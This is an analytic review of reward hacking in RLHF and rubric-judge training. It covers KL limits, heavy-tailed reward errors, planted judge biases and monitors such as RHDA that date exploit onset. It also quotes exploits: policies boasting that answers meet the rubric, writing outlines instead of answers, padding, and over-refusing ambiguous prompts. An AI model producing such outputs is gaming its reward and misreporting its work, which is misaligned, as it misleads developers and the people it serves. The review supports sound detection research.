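KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of answers under two models, not on the answers' quality. Consider two policies trained with the same penalty coefficient β, one to maximize the proxy score and the other to minimize it, when scores again follow a normal distribution. At their optima, the first raises the average score by s²/β and the second lowers it by the same amount, but both are s²/(2β²) nats from the starting model. In the project of Ziegler and colleagues, where the reward was reversed, the KL curve alone would not show which policy wrote the happy stories and which wrote the explicit ones.

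KL divergence also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning took a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the two methods. A limit of 10 nats could be loose for one method and strict for the other. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

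### When a small KL divergence is no protection

A KL limit might still be useful if staying close to the starting model guaranteed that a high reward reflected true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward U as the true quality V plus an error X, and shows that whether this guarantee holds depends on how often very large errors occur.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the proxy reward has such a distribution under the starting model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by making a few extremely overrated answers slightly more likely.

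For example, suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. When t is large, a policy can raise that chance to 1/t with little KL divergence.

- For t = 100, such answers go from one in a million to one in a hundred. The average reward rises by at least about 1, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats.
- For t = 1,000, they go from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average reward rises by at least about as much, and the divergence drops to 0.013 nats.

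If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, which is a light-tailed distribution, the same two changes would require KL divergences of about 50 and 500 nats. Exploiting larger errors requires less KL divergence when the tails are heavy and more when they are light.

On average, the policy in the heavy-tailed example gives answers no better than the starting model's, however high the policy's reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimization achieves nothing, even though the answers need not be terrible. A small random sample of answers would probably miss the exploit, but the exploit would be at the top of any list sorted by reward.

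A second, more reassuring theorem shows that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily good.

The researchers tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens included an outlier that left the result ambiguous, but its scores for the more realistic Llama text did not suggest heavy tails.

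Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. There are far too many possible sequences to search them all, so the researchers can't rule out a much better exploit.

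These results are for two small models from 2024, and a light-tailed reward is evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. Kwa and colleagues also don't expect training to always find the low-KL policies when they exist. A reward with a fixed maximum removes the problem. Many LLM judges give such rewards, but policies can still exploit them in other ways. For example, the policy that learned to answer only "Thought Process:" was trained with a maximum reward of 1.

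If reward models have light tails, the second theorem seems to imply that over-optimization should not happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors and quality are not independent. They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but makes errors only on middling answers. Only those answers can score higher than they deserve, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually selects middling answers. In real training, the overrated answers may be worse than middling. The 250-nat summaries fit this explanation, since they contained odd phrases that the reward model scored highly but that put people off.

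### A gold reward with the same blind spots

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often different reward models make the same errors, and so how independent a gold reward is likely to be. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text each version saw. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds, giving 25 per task and size.

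The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but differences appeared after optimization. When two reward models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, they selected different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared the selecting model's pretraining scored its selections higher than models with separate pretraining did. A gold reward model that shares the proxy's pretraining will therefore make the proxy look better than it is.

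Shared preference data caused a similar problem. The main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. Its scores fell in several reinforcement learning runs while the training objective kept improving, so it detected some over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues then used a PaLM 2 model not trained on those comparisons to choose between each policy's answers and the starting model's. This evaluation revealed more reward hacking, and win rates declined as KL divergence grew. They conclude that an evaluator trained on the proxy's data can overestimate performance.

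Combining reward models helped somewhat. In best-of-n summarization of Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining reached 90%. These win rates come from the larger T5 evaluator, so they may be too high.

The researchers also looked for changes in the outputs that the ensemble had not prevented. They identified five by hand and wrote simple measures to track them through training:

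- Lists: answers from the assistant increasingly took the form of a list, reaching roughly 50%.
- Length: summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Copying: the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post, allowing gaps, also doubled.
- Brevity: news summaries became much shorter when the reward was for factual consistency.
- Missing numbers: the same news summaries contained fewer and fewer figures, presumably because a summary without figures can't get one wrong.

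All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores didn't help. The preference data does little to explain the lists, since they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both far beyond anything in the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the finished policies with other models rather than with people, so their results don't show how much each habit bothered human readers, and a list is sometimes the best format for an answer. The evidence is stronger that the policies had moved well outside the text on which anyone had collected preferences, and that five reward models agreed about that text because they extrapolated in the same way. Wang and colleagues could score answers without their judge's bias because they had added the bias themselves,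 but a developer who doesn't yet know about a bias can't remove it.

### Can reward and KL curves reveal the decline?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that reward hacking is invisible in training by construction, and that the reward and KL curves together "provide no signal of this degradation". The paper has no experiment of its own and relies on Gao and colleagues. Bajaj describes their gold score as human preference, but it came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model.

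Their results support a narrower version of the claim. In the worked example above, the proxy reward rises by the same amount for each step in d before and after the gold reward peaks, and neither curve shows where that peak is. A developer who sees only those two curves for a new kind of run can't tell whether the run has passed the peak.

But the gold reward in those experiments was a predictable function of KL divergence. Someone who has measured the curve for a similar reward model and training method can estimate the KL divergence at which gold reward will peak in the next run, even if the new policy is a different size. This requires gold measurements from earlier runs, and a changed penalty, dataset or reward model may require new ones.

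The claim also fails for abrupt exploits. KL divergence rose sharply when one policy began replying with blank lines and when another shortened its answers to an opening phrase. A policy 250 nats from its starting point is cause for concern, whatever its reward. Bajaj assumes that KL divergence stays within its limit, which excludes the cases where it is most useful as a warning.

The heavy-tail theorem would have supported her claim better, since it describes policies with enormous rewards and almost no KL divergence. But that combination would look strange to a developer who knew how much reward normally comes with a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models and found no sign that either allows it. So the claim holds for exploits that grow gradually, as padding and stock phrases easily can, in runs with no earlier gold measurements for comparison.

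### Signals from inside the models

More recent work looks for reward hacking in the models' internal activations, which are available without a second judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces InfoRM, a reward model trained to form a compact representation of each answer by discarding information that doesn't help predict preferences. In that representation, hacked answers tend to lie far outside the range of the starting model's answers, and the method estimates how many of a policy's answers are such outliers. Developers can use the estimate to stop a run early.

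Like KL divergence, this measure is a distance from the starting model, so an unusually good answer could also be an outlier. It ignores changes in wording that don't affect preference, so it should raise fewer false alarms. The paper's hacked samples include both padded and overly cautious answers. An exploit that the starting model already used often, such as the copying an untrained summarizer might do, would stand out less.

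*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) defines energy loss as the summed sizes of the activations entering the policy's final layer minus the summed sizes of those leaving it. Energy loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning, and the paper links an excessive rise to reward hacking. It also proves that, under certain conditions, greater energy loss lowers the upper limit on how closely an answer can relate to its prompt.

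Energy loss could therefore plausibly detect answers that drift away from the question, such as a template that the policy applies to every post. The theory gives less reason to expect it to detect copying, because a copied summary is as closely tied to its prompt as a summary can be. A high value also doesn't identify which habit caused it.

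## Experiments on reward from language-model judges

Wang and colleagues' judge with a built-in bonus is part of a training environment called CHERRL. They tracked the score with and without the bonus, ran benchmarks on the finished models, read some of the outputs and tested automated readers, so most of the signals can be compared within their experiments.

### A judge with a planted bias

The reward in CHERRL is

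J_biased = J_unbiased + α·b

J_unbiased is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge checks only for the planted feature and sets b to 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half of a full rubric score. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two datasets. VerInstruct contains instructions with constraints that can be checked, and HealthBench contains health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They planted four biases:

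- Lexical: the judge favors certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and closings with "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone: the judge favors blessings and polite, reassuring endings.
- Self-praise: the judge favors answers that commend themselves.
- Format: the judge favors a rigid layout, which on VerInstruct meant three parts.

Two measurements determine when an exploit has taken hold. The first, the reward gap G(t), is the average of J_biased − J_unbiased over the answers at step t. Because b is either 0 or 1, G(t) is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of them do. The second, M(t), is the percentage of answers in the high-scoring slice (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) that contain the exploit, as detected by a text-matching program.

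An answer with the planted feature needs a rubric score of only 0.49 to enter the top-scoring group, while any other answer needs 0.99. Suppose that 10% of answers contain the feature and half of those reach 0.49, and that 5% of the remaining answers reach 0.99. Someone who read only top-scoring answers would then find the feature in about 53% of them, while a random sample of ten answers would contain about one case.

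Wang and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which both measurements, after smoothing, pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the slice, and took the most common result. Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, produced no exploit during training. The table gives the other six.

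| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploit had appeared. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers, defined as those with an unbiased score over 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds an exploit sooner when the feature is already more common in good answers. Self-praise fits this conclusion well because it was rarer in good answers and took more than 450 steps to become common.

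The follow-up runs support the conclusion less than the paper suggests. They repeated two settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0, and each exploit began earlier with the larger bonus. But at both values of α, the format exploit on VerInstruct began much later than the lexical exploit on HealthBench, despite having a higher odds ratio.

The exploits also spread at different speeds. "Feel free" closings rose from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, while the format exploit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The format seems to have been difficult for Qwen3-4B, which produced it only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, against at least 95% for the other three features. A developer who read outputs every 20 steps could have watched the format exploit grow, but the closing phrase might have gone from a minority of outputs to a majority between two readings.

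### Benchmarks that disagreed

Wang and colleagues also tested the finished models on benchmarks. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. In Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares the model's answers to difficult user questions with a reference model's answers.

| Model | VerInstruct training: IFBench | VerInstruct training: Arena-Hard | HealthBench training: HealthBench | HealthBench training: Arena-Hard |
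|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Tone bias | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

On the test closest to its training, every model that had learned an exploit scored below the model trained without a planted bias. The self-praise models lost the most, scoring 23.7 compared with 33.3 on IFBench and 36.1 compared with 47.4 on HealthBench. The lexical and tone models still beat the untrained model on HealthBench, so a developer who had no run without a planted bias for comparison would have considered both modest successes.

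The VerInstruct models ranked differently on Arena-Hard, where the self-praise model scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5. A developer who relied on this benchmark would have chosen the model that followed instructions worst. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploits also misled Arena-Hard's judge. That is plausible for self-praise, but after HealthBench training the score was lower with self-praise (8.5) than without it (10.6). The two-point gap between the VerInstruct models may also be partly due to chance, because a score near 10% on Arena-Hard's several hundred questions has a standard error of more than one point. The gap is therefore weak evidence that self-praise raised the score. The gap of almost ten points on IFBench is much harder to attribute to chance.

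On a third benchmark, WritingBench, every exploiting model scored 0.1 to 0.8 points below its clean counterpart, on scores that started at 4.5.

### What human readers could recognize

Five of the paper's authors read 120 answers from four of the runs, with ten answers per run from before onset, ten from around it and ten from afterwards. They read the answers in random order, without seeing the training step or the reward, and rated the exploit in each as absent, weak or dominant.

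The five raters agreed closely. Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement among raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.897. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the answers, and only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant" ratings.

The authors had read a definition of the planted exploit and practiced on examples before the audit, so it measures how consistently people recognize a known exploit. A developer reading outputs from an ordinary run has no such definition. The audit also left out the tone and lexical runs on HealthBench, whose polite closings would probably be the hardest to notice without a definition. High agreement also doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. Wang and colleagues don't report how the ratings differed before and after onset, so their figures can't confirm that readers would have chosen the same onset steps.

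Two authors also checked the unbiased judge by grading answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. An error of that size could obscure a small decline in the unbiased curve, but it can't affect the reward gap, because J_unbiased cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Automated readers without a description of the exploit

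The automated readers had a harder task than the authors. They received the prompts, answers, rubrics and step numbers, but no description of the exploit and no unbiased scores. (How reliable model readers are in other settings is a separate question.)

The most accurate method was RHDA, a language-model agent with tools for sampling answers, counting words and running code. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, and counted how often the suspected habit occurred at steps in between. Then it searched more closely where the count began to rise. The fixed monitors instead assessed each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three answers per step and the policy's reasoning. One version was also given the biased score.

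| Run | Onset range | RHDA | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | missed | missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91–95 | 86 | missed | missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 115–161 | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | missed | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 | 290 |

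RHDA's estimates were within the range in four runs and no more than six steps outside it in the other two. Both monitors missed all three HealthBench exploits. Access to the score didn't help, and in the three runs that the monitors flagged, the combined error grew from 217 steps to 300. The monitors never compared early answers with late ones, so they had little basis for flagging a polite closing.

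General-purpose coding agents also detected all six exploits but dated their onset less accurately. One agent that used the same language model as RHDA had a combined error of 198 steps, compared with RHDA's 120, which suggests that RHDA's search procedure accounts for part of its advantage. When the researchers limited RHDA to a few tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the exploit was obvious. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps and dated the "empower" exploit to step 631, more than 500 steps late.

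RHDA was better at identifying when an exploit began than what it was. One version attributed the "feel free" closings to growing length, although it cited the phrase as evidence. Another described the self-praise on HealthBench as a formatting template. A developer who relied on those labels might have penalized long answers without fixing the cause.

The test included only runs in which an exploit had developed, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. An agent that reported an exploit in every run would have flagged all six. Wang and colleagues note that the exploits in their successful case studies left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase, and that detecting subtler ones may require other methods.

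They derive advice for human auditors from the agent's traces. Someone who suspects a habit should count how often it appears at widely spaced training steps, find where it begins to rise, and read more answers from around that point. A convincing report would include answers from before, during and after the rise. An RHDA run cost about five cents, so a developer could use the agent to choose what a person should read.

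### Errors that a judge already had

A planted bias is easy to measure because it adds a fixed bonus for one feature. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead studies errors that judges make without a planted bias. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers using the same rubrics.

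Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three stronger judges considered unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini, showed about the same increase as the 7-billion-parameter one.

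The two training judges had looked much more alike on ordinary answers. The researchers compared their grades with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80, the same as the stronger models. Yet training with GPT-4o-mini produced roughly seven times as many wrongly credited criteria as training with GPT-OSS-120B. Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the judge that agreed well with human graders but accepted a bare colon as a correct answer.

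Most of the wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only part. For instance, a criterion might ask for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the judge would accept the recommendation alone. In the second, the judge credited a statement that the answer only implied. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-5.4 described the failures and a smaller model sorted them, so the categories also depend on models' judgments. The proportions barely changed during training, so someone who read a sample of early errors would have known what kinds to expect later.

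#### A stopping signal without a second judge

The same paper proposes a diagnostic that needs no judge. The researchers put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and calculated how probable the policy would find those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average of

[log π(y|x) − log π(y|x,C)] / (number of tokens in y)

This number is usually negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric that it would write with the rubric.

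The gap followed the stronger judges' scores closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97 within the four main runs. In each run, it peaked within 100 steps of their scores, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. This is an advantage over the reward curve, but the gap doesn't show what has gone wrong with the answers.

#### A larger decline on unfamiliar questions

*Rubric Dropout* reports the same divergence with another pair of judges, GPT-4o-mini for training Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold reward. On medical test questions, the gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold reward fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The reward on the training questions did not show these declines, averaging 98% and 95% in the last 200 steps of the two runs.

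The researchers argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a gold judge could still cause this divergence if its errors changed along with the policy's answers. They found supporting evidence in the outputs, which became less varied and more like templates.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but meeting any one criterion doesn't always earn the policy a reward. This raised the average gold reward over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% on science questions, and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The smallest model gained nothing on medical questions when 50% of the criteria were ignored.

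Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The ordinary science run had reached 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the late average of the best run with dropout. Regularly checking the gold reward and keeping the best checkpoint would therefore have preserved more quality than dropout did, though the gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

### Better by the rubric and worse overall

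A stronger judge can enforce only what the rubric contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined what the rubric leaves out by comparing the untrained model with the final medical model from the GPT-OSS-120B run, where the judge had made relatively few errors. The three stronger judges mostly preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't. On the 432 prompts where majority votes with and without the rubric both produced a clear winner, the two votes chose the same model only 28% of the time.

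The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

How the rubrics were weighted probably explains much of this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

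Longer answers made more claims, including a larger number of wrong ones. For a given prompt, however, the proportion of wrong claims had almost no correlation with how many criteria of the first kind an answer satisfied. The policy seems to have added errors mainly by saying more. Someone checking one sentence at a time might notice little change in accuracy, but a patient who read the whole answer would encounter more false statements.

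Other signals also looked good in this run. The self-internalization gap kept closing until the end, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric and doesn't measure what the rubric omits. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics. When the judges rated the HealthBench answers without rubrics, overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The fall was smaller than on the other questions, and HealthBench gives more weight to faults, about 22%.

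The case against the trained model depends partly on the judges' instructions, which made conciseness one of the five qualities and ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes what this policy had learned to do, and other instructions might have produced a closer result. No person compared the answers, and each setting had only one training run. However, all three judges agreed on the direction of the change, and between 68% and 73% of their individual verdicts favored the untrained model.

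### Full credit for every answer

*OPD Before RL* gives a more extreme example of a judge giving credit for missing content. A student model first learned to imitate answers that a larger model wrote while able to see the rubric. It then trained with reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, a search for mentions of the rubric and boasts flagged 75.2% of its answers.

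One prompt called for a derivation in statistical physics. The student replied that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this reply full marks. A model trained by a different method wrote out actual formulas and received 0.648.

At this step, all eight answers received full credit on 41.2% of prompts. The training algorithm rewards an answer for scoring above the average of the answers to the same prompt, so when all eight score 1.0, the rubric gives a real derivation no advantage over a claim of having written one. Other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, can still separate the answers. A developer also can't use the tied scores to choose which of the eight to read.

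When the same judge regraded the flagged answers under the stricter instructions, the average over all 4,096 answers at step 600 fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the judge's quotations lowered it to 0.404, a loss of about 0.57 per flagged answer. Qwen3-32B could evidently detect much of the missing content when instructed to look for it, so much of the fault lay in how the researchers had set up the grading.

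The average score of the comparison model, which was trained by the other method, fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search had flagged only 1.7% of its answers and the rest kept their original scores, so the small drop doesn't show how the stricter instructions would affect ordinary answers. A held-out test provides better evidence because GPT-4o-mini applied a similar standard to every answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of the comparison model still scored 0.829 on that test, so strict grading doesn't rule out high scores.

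The researchers suspect that the boasting began with the larger model, which was told to maximize the rubric score and may have included such claims in the answers that the student imitated. In another run, they asked the larger model simply to write complete answers. During reinforcement learning, the student then learned a different exploit, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it advised the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave this response 30 out of 30 points.

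The researchers needed a new rule to count these outlines. It flagged any response with at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average grade from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate advice about a procedure, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

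## Why averages hide exploits

An exploit can fill most of a model's answers without lowering its average score, as the boasts about meeting the rubric did. Many exploits are much less common, and some may be too rare to move the average. Real improvements elsewhere may also cancel the harm an exploit does, or the judge may favor the exploit and so raise the average. An exploit may also affect only certain prompts, users or training runs. These problems can occur together, but they call for different remedies. For example, more data helps with a rare exploit but not with a judge that favors it.

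### Rare exploits

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain an exploit, and each scores three standard deviations higher than it otherwise would. The average reward rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 standard deviations. In a batch of 512 rollouts, chance typically moves the average by about 0.044 standard deviations, so the rise looks like ordinary noise.

Averaging over more answers reduces the noise. If a share p of answers gains Δ standard deviations, the shift reaches twice the sampling error once the number of answers is at least

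4/(pΔ)²

Detecting the 2% exploit in the average reward takes about 1,100 answers. An exploit a tenth as common would take about 111,000, because the number needed grows with the square of the exploit's rarity. Training runs do produce that many answers, but the policy is also learning useful things in the meantime, which can easily raise the reward by more than 0.06. Even a perfectly measured average would not separate the exploit's effect from that useful learning.

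The same exploit is easier to see among the highest scores. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. The exploit raises that share more than eightfold, to about 1.1%. A developer can therefore notice the change by counting the answers above a fixed score, even though the average barely moves.

Win rates are even less sensitive. AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which a language model compares two models' answers, has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. An exploit in 1% of answers affects about eight prompts. If the model used to win half of those comparisons and now loses them all, its win rate falls by half a point. The exploit would have to ruin about 57 answers to lower the win rate by two standard errors. Detecting the half-point drop by the same standard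 would take about 40,000 comparisons.

### How many answers to read

A reader needs far fewer answers, because one clear example can be enough. If a share p of answers contains the exploit, a randomly chosen answer lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n such answers all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

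n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

| Share of answers with the exploit | Random answers to read |
|---|---|
| 13.9% | 21 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.6% | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare exploit at least once, someone has to read about 3/p answers, where p is the fraction of answers that contain it. At a minute per answer, that takes about five hours for a 1% exploit and 50 hours for a 0.1% exploit. Someone who reads 299 answers and finds no exploit can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%.

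*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 0.6% for an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5. It tested agents using tools rather than policies in preference training, so these figures only suggest what rates are plausible there.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. The same caution applies when deciding how many answers to read. If two unrelated exploits each appear in 0.5% of answers, their combined rate is 1%, and a sample of 299 answers will probably include an example of one or the other. But the sample has a 22% chance of missing any particular one.

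The formula assumes that the reader recognizes every example of the exploit. A reader who recognizes only half of them needs 598 answers to find an exploit that appears in 1% of answers. An equally common stock phrase that looks harmless until its third appearance takes about 630 answers to find.

Reading the highest-scoring answers first can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to find an exploit. If an exploit appears in 1% of all answers and every case is in the top-scoring 5%, it makes up 20% of that slice, and 14 answers drawn at random from the slice have about a 96% chance of including at least one case. In general, if an exploit appears in a share p of all answers, and a slice holds a share t of the answers and a share f of the exploit's cases, the exploit rate within the slice is pf/t. If the top 5% of answers contains only 5% of the cases, the rate is still 1% and sorting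 doesn't help. If it contains less than 5% of the cases, a random sample of all answers is better.

### When the top scores mislead

An exploit can raise the reward and still not reach the top of the list. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, or to refuse if the request was risky. Their simplest reward ignores both the image and the reference answer. Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, it gives these points:

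| Type of prompt | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The reference responses to ambiguous prompts are answers with a short safety note, but the policy earns 1.5 points more by refusing such a prompt than by answering it. Correctly refusing a risky prompt earns one point more than refusing an ambiguous one. In the training set that included ambiguous prompts, 245 of the 906 prompts were risky, so correct refusals could fill the top 5% of responses by reward several times over. Someone who read only those responses would see a well-behaved model.

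Sorting prompts by gain, the reward for the trained model's answer minus the reward for the starting model's, would work better here. A risky prompt that both models refuse gains almost nothing, while an ambiguous prompt that only the trained model refuses gains 1.5 points. Only corrected mistakes, such as a risky request that the starting model had answered, would rank higher.

Sorting is also less useful when many answers share the maximum score, as when a rubric judge gives full credit to all eight answers to a prompt. If 40% of answers tie for first place, and the 1% of answers that use an exploit are all among them, the exploit makes up 2.5% of the tied group. The reader then needs to read 119 answers instead of 14.

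### Gains that cover losses

Yao and colleagues also tried a reward that gives points for words shared with a reference answer and slightly penalizes refusing ambiguous prompts. To evaluate it, they had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, score answers from 0 to 10 before and after reinforcement learning. In a separate check, the same judge decided whether each of the trained model's answers was reward hacking. The test set had 320 clearly benign or clearly risky prompts.

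| Model size (parameters) | Average change in score | Answers that got worse | Answers judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +0.21 | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | +0.48 | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | +0.01 | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | +0.22 | 26.4% | 11.9% |

At every model size, at least a quarter of the answers got worse, even though the average score did not fall. For the smallest model, two in five answers got worse while the average rose by 0.21 points. If those answers lost one point each, the rest must have gained about one point each. A developer who saw only the average would rightly conclude that training had helped overall, but would not know how many answers it had made worse.

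An answer can score lower without an exploit, because a judge can score two equally good answers differently and even a better model will do worse on some prompts. The last column is a more direct measure, but it includes faults that the starting model already had. Both columns also rely on a single model's judgments, which no person checked. These problems cast more doubt on the number of harmed answers than on the general point that the average score can rise while many answers get worse. The share of worse answers comes from the same scores as the average, so reporting it takes no extra grading.

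### Averages that rise because of the exploit

Under the simpler reward, the gold judge's average score for the smallest model fell by 0.98 points while the training reward rose. The judge classified 42.6% of that model's answers as hacking. A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading rise in reward.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the reward gains came disproportionately from hacked answers. They took the prompts on which the trained model's answer earned more reward than the starting model's, and calculated the share of those answers that the gold judge called hacking. For the smallest and largest models, under both rewards, this share was higher than the hacking rate over all prompts. Bayes' rule explains what that means:

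P(hacked | reward rose)/P(hacked) = P(reward rose | hacked)/P(reward rose)

If the left side is greater than 1, so is the right side, which means hacked answers were more likely than answers in general to have gained reward. A developer who sorted answers by gain would therefore have found the hacked ones sooner than by reading at random.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. Their measure doesn't fully establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the starting model's answer was already a failure. If both models wrongly refuse a prompt and the trained one uses fewer words, a length penalty of 0.01 points per word gives its refusal the higher reward, and the old failure counts as newly rewarded. The drop of 0.98 points is stronger evidence that training made the answers worse, since it comes from comparing answers to the same prompts before and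 after training.

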